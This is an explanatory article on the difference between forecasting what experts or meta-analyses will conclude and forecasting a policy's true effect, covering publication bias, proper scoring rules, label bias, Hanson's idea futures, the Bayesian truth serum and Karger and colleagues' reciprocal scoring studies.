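# Forecasting what experts will conclude and forecasting what is true

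## The two targets and how they come apart

A forecast is a prediction that someone can later score. Forecasts of elections, storms and share prices are easy to score because anyone can look up the outcome. Forecasts of a policy's effect are harder to score because nobody can observe the effect directly. A person who took a training course cannot also have skipped it, so researchers estimate the course's effect by comparing groups of people. A forecaster can therefore choose between two targets. A consensus forecast predicts what a named group of experts will believe, or what the pooled studies of their field will show, at a stated future date, while an effect forecast predicts the effect itself. The choice matters to people who run forecasting tournaments and to developers who train AI models on scored predictions, because both people and models get better at whatever the scores reward.

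### One question with several answers

Suppose a labour ministry asks whether a new training course raises employment, and by how much. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) collected 857 separate estimates from 207 studies of training courses, job-search help and subsidised work for unemployed people. In the studies that measured the chance of being in work, the average effect was 1.6 percentage points in the first year or so after the programme, 5.4 points in the second year and 8.7 points after that.

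The ministry could score a forecaster's two-year forecast for the new course against any of three things. The quickest is the next evaluation of the course, but results vary widely between evaluations. In the collection, 52% of the estimates at the one-to-two-year mark were positive and statistically significant (too far from zero to be easily explained by chance), while the rest were either indistinguishable from zero or negative. A slower option is to wait ten years and use the pooled estimate from every study done by then. The ministry could also convene twenty labour economists and have them vote on whether courses of this kind work.

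Each of these procedures, which forecasters call the question's resolution, yields an answer someone can write down. The true effect, θ, has no such procedure. It is the difference between the share of participants in work after two years and the share who would have been in work had the course never run. It has a definite value only once someone has specified the outcome, the population and the period. Card and colleagues found larger average effects for women, for the long-term unemployed and in recessions, so "the effect of job training" is not a single number without those details.

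Experts can draw different conclusions from the same studies, depending on how they summarise them. Card and his co-authors summarised the studies they collected both by effect size and by "sign and significance", counting how many estimates were significantly positive. The two summaries agreed overall, but less well for young participants. For this group, the average effects on employment were small at every horizon, while the count of significant results looked more favourable in the long run. A panel that counts significant results could therefore endorse youth programmes that a panel looking at effect sizes would judge weak.

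Another problem is that the evaluations compare participants with non-participants. If a graduate of the course takes a job that another unemployed person would otherwise have taken, the comparison counts the graduate's gain but not the other person's loss. A ministry that cares about total employment therefore needs a different θ from the one these studies estimate, and no summary of the studies can supply it, however well researchers carry them out.

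### How fields pool their studies

A meta-analysis averages the estimates from many studies of one question, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Averaging lets chance errors cancel, as when one study happens to recruit unusually employable people and another happens to recruit unusually unemployable ones. In *The Sequential Nature of Science*, Mikhaeil, Green and Blei (2025) treat the running result of a meta-analysis as a measure of what a scientific community believes, and use it to track how a consensus forms study by study. That makes it a natural candidate for the eventual consensus, written C, which is the estimate or verdict that a named group of experts will hold, or that the field's meta-analyses will give, at a stated future date.

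In the standard model, each study's result is the sum of the true effect, a bias peculiar to that study, and sampling error. The model assumes that the biases average out to zero across studies. Researchers cannot test this assumption from the data, because if every study overstated the effect by the same amount, the results would look the same as if the studies were unbiased and the effect were larger by that amount. The error common to a field's studies is their shared bias, written B, and adding more studies of the same kind does not reduce it.

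Publication bias is a well-known source of shared bias. Striking or statistically significant results are published more often than null ones, so the studies available for pooling are a biased sample. Suppose the true effect is 0.05 standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, a unit that allows different studies to be compared. Suppose also that each study has a standard error of 0.10 SD and that journals print only positive results that pass the usual 5% significance test. A study then needs an estimate of about 0.20 SD to be published, and the published estimates average 0.24 SD, nearly five times the true effect. Pooling a thousand of them reduces the random error but leaves the average near 0.24 SD. If the true effect were 0.50 SD, the same filter would barely change the average, because nearly every study would pass it.

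Real filters are less strict than this one, but the pattern also appears in richer models. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, simulated scientific fields in which each reported estimate is a true effect plus a shared bias plus an individual error. Suppressing null results raised the published average, most of all where the true effects were small. This doesn't mean that a given literature is biased. Other researchers had reported a lopsided pattern in minimum-wage estimates, but Card and colleagues found nothing significant when they ran the standard tests for publication bias on the job-programme estimates. They suspected some bias in any particular study but saw no strong reason to think the biases went in one direction.

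### How scores shape a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting what they believe. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) describes broad agreement across disciplines that scoring rules for probability forecasts should be proper. The best-known example is the Brier score, usually defined as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

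Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance. The expected squared gap between their forecast and the outcome is 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 50%, and 0.30 if they report 100%, so they do best by reporting what they believe. But the expected absolute gap is 0.42 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%, so under that rule they do better by claiming certainty. The absolute gap is an improper rule for probabilities, and a forecaster who learns from it will learn to exaggerate.

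A forecaster predicting a quantity, such as the size of an effect, minimises their expected squared error by reporting the mean of their beliefs, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) sets out.

A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report their honest beliefs, but only about whatever determines the score. If a panel's vote decides the outcome, the rule elicits their beliefs about the vote. Specialists in forecast verification face a related problem with faulty measurements. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) treats the distinction between the unobserved truth and the flawed record used for scoring as fundamental to interpreting any score. When forecasts of policy effects are scored against expert consensus, that consensus is the flawed record.

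### What the best consensus forecast contains

The pieces so far combine into one equation for the eventual consensus:

C = θ + B + noise

The noise is whatever chance error remains after pooling. It averages zero, whatever the forecaster knows. Write x for everything the forecaster does know when making the forecast, and E[ · | x] for an average over everything they don't know. If the forecaster reports a number f and someone scores it by squared error against C, the expected score is

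E[(f − C)² | x] = Var(C | x) + (f − E[C | x])²

The first term on the right is the scatter of the consensus around its expected value, and the forecaster can do nothing about it. The second term falls to zero when f equals E[C | x]. The noise contributes nothing to that average, so the best consensus forecast is

E[C | x] = E[θ | x] + E[B | x]

that is, the expected effect plus the expected bias. The best effect forecast is E[θ | x] alone.

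Suppose a forecaster expects a small educational programme to have a true effect of 0.05 SD. Knowing the field's publication practices, they also expect the pooled estimate to be 0.10 SD too high. Their best consensus forecast is therefore 0.15 SD, three times the true effect they expect. The forecast is honest, because the question was about the pooled estimate. But a ministry willing to buy the programme for any effect above 0.10 SD would buy it based on the consensus forecast and decline based on the forecast of the true effect.

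The average penalty for forecasting the wrong target is the square of the expected bias, here 0.10² = 0.01, whichever target is used for scoring. In a tournament, a forecaster who reports 0.05 would lose on average by 0.01 to one who reports 0.15 if the organisers scored against the consensus, but would win by the same margin if they scored against the true effect.

Unlike bias, noise doesn't change which report scores best, because it adds the same amount to everyone's expected score. It does make it take longer to tell good forecasters from bad ones by their scores. If the consensus scatters around its expected value by 0.20 SD on each question, it would take about 64 independent questions like this one for the average gap of 0.01 between the two forecasters to reach twice its own standard error. Asking more questions over time solves this problem but doesn't remove the bias, and only makes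 it clearer to everyone that reporting 0.15 scores best.

*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that when forecasters report a whole range of probabilities instead of just a best guess, noise in the quantity used for scoring generally favours more spread-out forecasts. If a forecaster's uncertainty about the effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 SD, and the consensus differs from the effect by independent, unbiased noise of the same size, the consensus forecast should have a standard deviation of about 0.07 SD. That forecast is still centred correctly for the effect itself, but its stated confidence is too low.

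### Why better information can make things worse

Statisticians call this problem label bias. It arises when an analyst can't observe the outcome of interest and trains a model on a proxy instead. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, show that linear regression recovers the right relationship on average if the proxy's errors are uncorrelated with the predictors and the true outcome. If the errors are correlated with either, the model fits them too, and its predictions are systematically wrong. In their example, people with diabetes are more likely to be diagnosed if they have access to healthcare, so a model trained on diagnoses will understate the risk for people without access. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, had already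 warned that algorithms trained on mismeasured health data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that extra information can improve predictions of a stand-in while worsening predictions of the truth. The paper considers models that predict future arrests as a stand-in for future offending. In one example, two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Knowing the neighbourhood helps to predict who will be arrested again. But it took fewer offences to build the same record there, so if neighbourhood has little influence on behaviour, that person is probably less likely to reoffend. In the paper's simulations, adding neighbourhood to the model improved predictions of arrests but worsened predictions of offending when neighbourhood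 was only weakly linked to behaviour.

The same thing can happen with forecasts of a field's conclusions. Imagine two literatures, each with an expected true effect of 0.05 SD. The expected bias is 0.10 SD in one and zero in the other. A forecaster who cannot tell the literatures apart predicts a consensus of 0.10 for both. A better-informed forecaster predicts 0.15 and 0.05, which is much more accurate as a forecast of the consensus but less accurate as a forecast of the true effect. Measured against the true effect, the uninformed forecaster is 0.05 too high on both questions, for an average squared error of 0.0025. The informed forecaster is 0.10 too high on the first and right on the second, for an average squared error of 0.005.

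The trouble comes from how a forecaster uses the information. Someone forecasting the true effect would also want to know which literature was tilted, but would subtract the tilt from the published evidence, while someone forecasting the consensus learns to leave it in. Not every added fact carries this risk. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved that more information generally helps predict both the stand-in and the truth if the two differ only by independent noise.

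### Verdicts of yes or no

Expert panels often issue verdicts instead of estimates. Verdicts are worth working through separately because forecasting them involves probabilities, which can mislead in a different way. Suppose, again for illustration, that a policy has a 50% chance of working. If it works, there is a 90% chance that the field will eventually conclude that it does. If it doesn't work, there is still a 40% chance that the field will conclude that it does. Here are the expected results for a hundred such policies.

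| | Field concludes "works" | Field concludes "does not work" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy works | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Policy does not work | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

A calibrated forecaster's 65% forecasts come true 65% of the time. For each of these policies, the calibrated consensus forecast is 65% and the calibrated effect forecast is 50%. Under the squared-gap score, where lower is better, a person who says 65% averages 0.2275 against the field's verdicts and 0.2725 against the truth. A person who says 50% averages 0.25 against both.

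In this example, the field's verdict is still evidence about whether the policy works. The probability that it works rises from 50% to about 69% (45 in 65) if the field concludes that it does, and falls to about 14% (5 in 35) if the field concludes that it doesn't.

Can anyone get from the 65% back to the 50%? Yes, with both of the field's rates in hand. Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a short derivation. Subtract the rate of false "works" verdicts from the forecast, then divide by the difference between the two rates:

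(0.65 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.50

Converting a consensus forecast into an effect forecast requires knowing both how often the field endorses policies that work and how often it endorses policies that fail. Suppose the first rate is 90% and the second is unknown. If the second rate is 20%, a consensus forecast of 65% corresponds to an effect forecast of 64%. If it is 60%, the same consensus forecast corresponds to an effect forecast of about 17%. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. A field that concludes "works" 65% of the time whether or not the policy works will produce a 65% consensus forecast for every policy, so the forecast can't be used to work out whether a policy works.

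Nearly equal rates are almost as bad as equal ones, because they magnify errors. A 5-point error in the consensus forecast becomes a 10-point error in the recovered effect forecast when the rates are 90% and 40%, and a 50-point error when they are 70% and 60%.

Errors that are equally likely in either direction also distort probabilities, by moving them towards 50%. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a study of stand-in outcomes in decision-making with algorithms, identifies errors whose rate depends on the true answer, as in the table above, as the kind that bias a model trained on the stand-in when it optimises for accuracy. If the field instead errs 10% of the time whichever answer is true, the more likely answer stays the same but its probability changes. By the general formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), a policy with an 80% chance of working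 has a 74% chance of a "works" verdict, and one with a 20% chance has a 26% chance. The claim that noise does no lasting harm therefore holds for forecasts of an average size but not for forecasts of a verdict.

### Finding out the error rates

A tournament could correct the score instead of the forecast. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) describes scores that use a biased stand-in for the truth but still reward forecasters for reporting their honest beliefs about the truth. With the rates in the table, a forecaster would receive, after a "works" verdict, 1.2 times the score for a policy that worked minus 0.2 times the score for one that did not. A "does not work" verdict has its own pair of weights. Averaged over the field's mistakes, the result equals the score the forecaster would have received against the truth, so the best report is again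 50%.

Both repairs depend on knowing the error rates. For medical tests, the standard way to learn them is to run the test on people whose condition has been established by a better method. Edwards and colleagues give an example from East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Using error rates from a separate validation study, they lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, because the validation study had tested few people without HIV.

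Policy research has no laboratory assay to serve as the better method. The nearest equivalent is to repeat studies more carefully, but *Replication Markets* (2020), an account of a project on forecasting replications, acknowledges that this is possible for only a small fraction of studies. It proposes estimating the error rates from the forecasters' own predictions, an idea that Liu and Chen had already worked out in detail. The method infers accuracy from how often forecasters agree, and it assumes that their errors are independent given the truth. That assumption fits poorly here, because forecasters who have all read the same biased literature will agree because of that shared bias, and the method will count their agreement as accuracy.

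### When the two targets coincide

A consensus can differ from the truth for reasons other than shared bias. On the date chosen for checking the forecast, it may still rest on older and weaker methods. Experts may also have answered a slightly different question from the one the forecaster was asked, as when evaluations of participants are used to judge the effect on total employment. Sometimes experts have reached no verdict by that date, which is common enough with disputed policies to need separate treatment.

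When none of these applies, the distinction makes no practical difference. If the field has answered the same question by the stated date, and the forecaster has no reason to expect its estimate to err in one direction more than the other, then E[B | x] is zero and the same number is the best forecast for both targets. This holds even if the field shares a bias, provided nobody could have guessed its direction, because such a bias makes the consensus wrong without changing the best forecast.

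The two targets can also differ and still lead to the same decision. A ministry choosing the better of two programmes can safely use consensus forecasts if the expected bias is the same for both, because adding a constant to each doesn't change which one ranks higher. That bias could still mislead the ministry about whether either programme is worth its cost.

Forecasts of a field's verdicts and of policies' effects can also match because the field's two kinds of mistake balance. If the field again endorses 90% of policies that work and 40% of those that don't, and each policy has an 80% chance of working, then out of 100 policies it endorses 72 of the 80 that work and 8 of the 20 that don't, or 80 in total. The consensus forecast and the effect forecast are then both 80%, even though the field is wrong about 16 of the policies.

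## The case for forecasting where expert opinion will settle

The simplest argument for forecasting the consensus is that people will eventually be able to observe it. In 2036 anyone will be able to read that year's meta-analyses of a training course, whereas nobody will ever observe how many of its graduates would have found work without it. This only makes the consensus a convenient target, but its defenders also hold that bias mostly affects early opinion. In the equation C = θ + B + noise, where C is the consensus, θ the true effect and B the bias, they expect the predictable part of B to shrink as forecasts look further ahead. Eventually, a person paid to predict the consensus could do no better than predict the effect.

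### Truth as the opinion investigators would reach

In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a stronger claim by defining the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". One of his examples was the speed of light. Some investigators measured it from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and others with apparatus on Earth. Their results differed at first but converged as each improved their method. On Peirce's definition, the final consensus is always true, so only unfinished inquiry can be biased.

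The standard objection is that some facts leave no trace to investigate. For example, no amount of study will recover what a particular person ate for breakfast on a given day ten years ago. Either there is no truth about the breakfast, which seems absurd, or truth is something other than what investigators would agree on. Peirce raised this objection himself, and his examples included the lost books of the ancients. He replied that nobody should assume a meaningful question would remain unanswered if inquiry went far enough, and pointed out that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. This reply is much less convincing for the breakfast, because stars still send light that we can study, while the breakfast left no evidence.

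Evidence of a policy's effects can be lost in the same way. If nobody ran a good trial of a course during a particular recession, nobody can run one now. Later researchers can study similar courses in similar recessions, but they have to assume that the courses and recessions are similar enough.

Peirce also conceded that human perversity could delay agreement indefinitely, and could even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary belief for as long as the species lasts. He did not count such a belief as the truth. His fated opinion therefore has no date, but a forecasting tournament can only score a consensus as of some date. His view gives tournaments a reason to choose a late one, though it also implies that no date is late enough to guarantee experts will have reached the truth.

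### Betting on a future verdict

A century later the economist Robin Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, proposed a way to pay people for being right about where opinion would settle. He complained that universities reward academics for being popular. Journals, funders and tenure committees judge researchers by what other insiders think today, and someone whose unusual idea wins acceptance decades later may have left the profession by then. Alfred Wegener published his theory of continental drift in 1915. His contemporaries told him it was impossible, and he died an outcast in 1930. Geologists began to take the theory seriously in the 1960s. Hanson suspected that some of Wegener's peers had found it plausible all along but kept quiet to protect their careers.

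His remedy was a market in what he called idea futures. An author writes a precise claim and finds an organisation willing to judge it later. A bank then sells coupons in pairs, at $10 a pair. One coupon pays $10 if the judges uphold the claim, and the other pays $10 if they reject it, so the bank owes $10 either way and takes no risk. People trade the two coupons separately. If the first coupon sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance that the judges will uphold the claim.

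Wegener could have opened such a market, with a panel of geologists to judge it in a hundred years, and offered a small bet at odds implying at least a 20% chance that he was right. Critics who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave those odds unchallenged.

Much of the design is meant to limit how often judges are needed. Their fee comes out of the coupons' value on the judging date, which gives traders a reason to sell beforehand, once opinion has settled. If a market's pot is too small to pay for a verdict, the bank stakes all of it on a lottery. In Hanson's example, fees are capped at 10% of the pot, so a $10 pot can't pay a judge who charges $5, and the bank stakes the $10 on a chance to win $50. If it wins, 10% of the pot covers the judge's fee. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and no verdict is needed. Judges can also rule, say, 98% in favour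 of a claim, in which case the bank pays 98% of the coupon's value. To encourage judges to be careful, part of their fee can go into bets that a later and better-funded panel will agree with them.

In *Idea Futures*, an article for the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson described a futures market as a way of creating an immediate consensus about a future consensus, and gave an imaginary example. In 1992 a physics student has an idea for detecting neutrinos that his professors dismiss. He pays to have judges check the wording of his claim, sets the verdict for 2013 and opens the market at 30%. The price drops to 2% when his university bets against him, and to 1% when his main critic publishes a refutation. Then another student finds a weak step in the refutation, laboratories run experiments, and by 2008 the price has reached 98%. The student sells his stake, which cost $20,000, at a profit of $700,000.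 The judges never meet, because the last traders sell before the judging date. His profit came from other traders changing their minds, knowing that the judges could still be called on for a verdict in 2013.

### Why a distant date changes the target

Predicting the consensus of 2126 differs from reporting what experts think now, because that consensus will rest on experiments, data and methods that nobody has yet. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly argued in 2021 that people in 2026 would know at least as much and have five more years of data, so asking what they would think comes close to asking what is true.

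Probability theory supports this, under one condition. Suppose the evidence available today gives a policy a 50% chance of working, and suppose future experts will collect more evidence and weigh it correctly. They may end up at 90% or at 10%. If a forecaster could already tell that 90% was the likelier end point, that would itself be evidence for the policy, and today's figure should have been above 50%. The average of the possible future opinions therefore has to equal the best present estimate:

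E[C | x] = E[θ | x]

Forecasting what experts will conclude and forecasting what is true have the same answer when future experts weigh the evidence correctly, even if present experts don't. A forecaster who thinks a field has made a mistake can score well by saying so if the forecast resolves far in the future, but will only lose points by it if the forecast resolves soon.

In the earlier example, the educational programme has an expected true effect of 0.05 SD and a pooled estimate that is 0.10 SD too high. Suppose the forecaster gives the field an 80% chance of removing the whole bias within fifty years and a 20% chance of keeping it. The expected bias in fifty years is then 0.02 SD, so the best forecast of the consensus at that point is 0.07 SD, compared with 0.15 SD for next year's consensus. Using the fifty-year forecast, the ministry that wanted an effect of at least 0.10 SD would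 correctly decline the programme. This result depends on the 80% estimate, and how often fields correct themselves is an empirical question.

In *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggested stating a claim in clear abstract language and betting on what academics will believe about it in a century or two, if they have reached a strong consensus by then. Research funders would subsidise the trading. He preferred broad questions to questions about a single experiment, because a subsidy on one experiment mostly pays the people who run it, while funders usually care about the broad answer. Narrow questions do, however, leave judges less room for creative interpretation. He thought research was usually less worth funding on questions where no strong consensus forms.

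Voiding bets when no strong consensus forms protects bettors from questions that never settle, but it also changes what the price means. Imagine 100 claims, half of them true. Academics reach a strong and correct consensus on 40 of the 50 true claims but on only 20 of the 50 false ones, so bets on the other 40 claims are void. A well-informed trader who can't tell the claims apart should price each bet at 67% (40 in 60), although only 50% of the claims are true. This could easily happen with policies, because a few good studies can establish a large effect, while researchers can always justify another study when the effect is near zero.

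### Thicke's objections and Hanson's replies

In *Prediction Markets for Science* (2017), the philosopher Michael Thicke asked whether prediction markets would do more harm to science than the problems they are meant to fix. Prediction markets earned their reputation on elections, which end on a known date with a result that needs little interpretation, and he doubted that their success would carry over to open scientific questions. Hanson had foreseen much of this difficulty in 1990, though some of his replies are stronger than others.

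Hanson had the most trouble with questions that take a long time to settle. He pointed out that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds without counting on living to ninety, because they can sell at any time. But he conceded that over several decades the extra return from being right may be too small to bother with, and that someone might hold a price at the wrong level, hoping that better-informed traders would give up first. He hoped that subsidies and bets linking slow questions to quicker ones would help.

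Astral Codex Ten suggests a chain of five-year markets, each paying out according to the price in the next, with only the last paying out on the actual event. Someone who knows that the true chance is 52% when the price is 50% would normally earn only 4% over five years. These markets would therefore pay traders for naming the range in which the next price will fall, which might make small corrections worthwhile.

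Under either arrangement, most traders collect their money from other traders within a few years. Someone who bought Wegener's coupons in 1920 and had to sell in 1930 would probably have lost money on a correct theory. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes illustrated this problem with a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. The distant verdict keeps the price accurate only if enough traders can wait for it, or expect to sell to someone who can.

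Secrecy is another worry, because a laboratory that plans to bet has a reason to hide its results. Hanson replied that it would not hide them for long. In his example, a laboratory spends $300,000 measuring whether the neutrino's mass exceeds a certain value, then quietly buys coupons once it has the answer. It can't profit until the price moves, so it tries to convince everyone of its result, and it makes $400,000. He admitted that the incentive to disclose is weaker when researchers can't tell which side of the bet a finding supports, because they may prefer to withhold it.

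A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that betting on a dated consensus would also encourage people to publish false results, and another commenter replied that academics already have many incentives to do that. That is true, but the bet adds a new one. Hanson argued that markets on basic questions about nature are fairly safe from sabotage because nobody can change the answer. But people can change a consensus, and a trader who has bet on one gains by moving it toward that bet, whether or not the new belief is correct.

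Hanson would let judges rule that a badly worded claim is too vague to decide. He relied on competition to deal with biased judges. Traders could choose which panel's verdict to bet on, and if coupons on the same claim kept selling at different prices under two panels, the gap would point to a suspected bias in one of them. This works for a bias peculiar to one panel, but not for a bias that every qualified panel has learned from the same literature, because their coupons will sell at the same price.

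His most general reply was that any system of rewards needs someone to decide what counts as good work, and that peer review already leaves this decision to current insiders. This seems right as a comparison with peer review, because a verdict in 2090 would be less influenced by today's fashions than a referee's report is, though it would be influenced by the fashions of its own time.

### Scoring answers against other people's answers

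Another group of methods, known as peer prediction, needs no verdict. Organisers score people's reports against one another as soon as they have collected them, and researchers have begun to try this with AI models.

The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec described one of the best-known versions, the Bayesian truth serum, in *Science*, in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rest, called the information score, rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted:

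information score = log(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The method works because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Someone who doubts a programme should expect doubt to be more common than a believer would. So each side thinks the group as a whole underestimates how common its view is, and expects its honest answer to score well.

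Suppose each expert on a large panel initially gives a programme a 50% chance of working. They all know that 80% of them will see favourable evidence if it works, and 60% will if it doesn't, because favourable studies are easier to find. An expert who sees favourable evidence raises their estimate to 57%, answers "yes", and expects 71% of the panel to say the same. An expert who sees unfavourable evidence lowers their estimate to 33%, answers "no", and expects 67% of the panel to say "yes".

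| | If the programme works | If it does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Experts answering "yes" | 80% | 60% |
| Average prediction of that share | 70% | 70% |
| Information score for "yes" | +0.13 | −0.15 |
| Information score for "no" | −0.39 | +0.27 |

The experts don't know which column they are in, but doubters and believers both expect to do best by answering honestly. A doubter, who gives the first column a one-in-three chance, expects about +0.05 from answering "no" and −0.06 from answering "yes". A believer expects +0.01 from "yes" and −0.10 from "no".

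In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same pair of questions to decide which answer to trust. Their rule is to pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people have heard of Philadelphia, so they say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. "No" loses the vote but gets more votes than predicted, so the rule selects the correct answer.

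The rule also works on the panel in the table. A majority answers "yes" in both columns, so a majority vote would favour the programme whether or not it works. But more people answer "yes" than predicted in the first column (80% against 70%) and fewer do in the second (60% against 70%), so the surprisingly popular answer is right both times. This is a serious reply to the objection that collecting opinions can only repeat a field's mistakes, because in the second column the method finds the right answer using responses from a panel whose majority is wrong.

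The rule succeeds because the experts know how lopsided their evidence is. Suppose journals reject more null results than anyone realises, so that 80% of experts see favourable evidence even when the programme fails. The experts, still believing the old figures, would predict that about 70% will vote "yes". In fact 80% would, and the rule would endorse a programme that doesn't work. The experts whose doubts exposed the error in the first version would not have those doubts here, because nobody published the studies that would have prompted them.

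### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, simplify the task by asking forecasters only about other forecasters. They recruit people with strong track records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median.

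This allows organisers to ask directly about cause and effect. In an ordinary tournament, they might ask how many people will die if the government mandates masks and how many if it doesn't, then score only the forecast for whichever happens. But governments are more likely to impose a mandate when an epidemic is bad, so an honest forecaster could predict more deaths with a mandate while believing that masks save lives. Karger and colleagues instead ask for the number of deaths if the mandate began at once with everything else unchanged, and the number with no sudden change of policy. The difference is the mandate's forecast effect. Nobody will observe both numbers, but the other group can supply a median for each within days.

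The obvious risk is that everyone settles on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate it with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. If they all give the same answer, none can gain by changing theirs alone, so agreeing on 0 is an equilibrium, just as agreeing on 100 million or 500 million is.

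The paper rules out the two lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that anyone who does the work expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the modelling too. The argument would still hold if serious modelling led everyone to 500 million and the true figure were 900 million. It shows that the prize can draw out the answer diligent people would reach, but not how accurate that answer is.

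Choosing the forecasters carefully matters for the same reason. Astral Codex Ten notes that if a tournament contains many weak forecasters, the strong ones will predict the weak ones' answers and copy them. A forecaster might also ignore a useful fact that the other group is unlikely to know. Karger and colleagues propose using large groups to address this. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. They also suggest anonymous membership and more than two teams, to guard against friends on opposite teams agreeing on their answers by telephone.

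### A test on questions with known answers

In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked 1,479 people recruited online in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil and share prices, temperatures and the number of earthquakes. For each quantity, participants gave five percentiles of a probability distribution, from the 5th to the 95th. After exclusions, 423 people competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, 428 competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments), and 433 formed a control group whose prizes were drawn by lot.

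The study measured error on a scale where lower is better and the control group's mean is zero. For central forecasts, people rewarded for matching the panel had a median score of −0.52 and people rewarded for matching reality had −0.53, a difference well within chance. The control group's median was −0.34 and the superforecasters' was −0.87. When the researchers scored all five points of each forecast, people rewarded for matching the panel were somewhat less accurate than those rewarded for matching reality, with a median of −0.51 against −0.61.

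So people can forecast well when their reward depends on a panel's opinion rather than on events. But the 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict the actual outcomes, so one side of the exercise still had a reason to be right about events. That isn't the case when two groups predict only each other.

### Ranking thirteen COVID-19 policies

In the second study, two groups did predict each other. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters and gave them two weeks to forecast total US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. The teams forecast deaths first with no sudden change of policy, and then with each of eleven policies and two bundles of policies adopted immediately. These are the median forecasts across both teams of deaths avoided in 2020.

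| Policy | Deaths avoided in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Short-term bundle (mask mandate, stay-at-home order, free masks) | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Long-term bundle (closed schools, vaccine prize, contact tracing) | 20,000 |
| Making and distributing masks | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
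| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The forecasts are consistent with each other. The separate forecasts for the three parts of the short-term bundle add up to 64,750, and the forecast for the whole bundle is lower, as it should be if masks matter less to people who are staying at home. The vaccine prize is forecast to save no lives in 2020 and about 5,500 in 2021. The two teams' estimates for 2020 also agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings).

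Agreement between the teams shows that the method gives stable answers, but teams that shared an error would agree just as closely. Karger and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against later research. A study of 114 areas of Europe found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, in line with the forecasts. Several other analyses found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy, although the order described in the tournament was stricter than most real American ones.

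The Astral Codex Ten reviewer compared the ranking with a well-known paper on government interventions by Brauner and colleagues and found that the two roughly agreed, except on stay-at-home orders. Even a perfect match would not have impressed the reviewer much, because a sensible forecaster might have just found that paper and reported its results. If so, any bias in the paper would carry over into the forecasts.

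### When forecasters expect a bias, and when they share one

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that bias can be a problem, because a forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic will do best by being too optimistic as well. But they argue that if everyone in the tournament has a strong record, assuming the others are biased is no longer a good way to win.

In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 12 of the 19 participants who responded said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, by about 15% on average. When asked for reasons, four people said the other group might be biased in a certain direction, and seven said their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's even if it was inaccurate. The departures seem to have been modest, but the organisers had picked these forecasters for their track records.

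The paper's formal model shows where the reply gives way. Each forecaster cares to some degree about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the other forecasters' average f̄, with weight π, which grows with the prize. The best report is a weighted average of what they expect each to be:

f = (α E[θ] + π E[f̄]) / (α + π)

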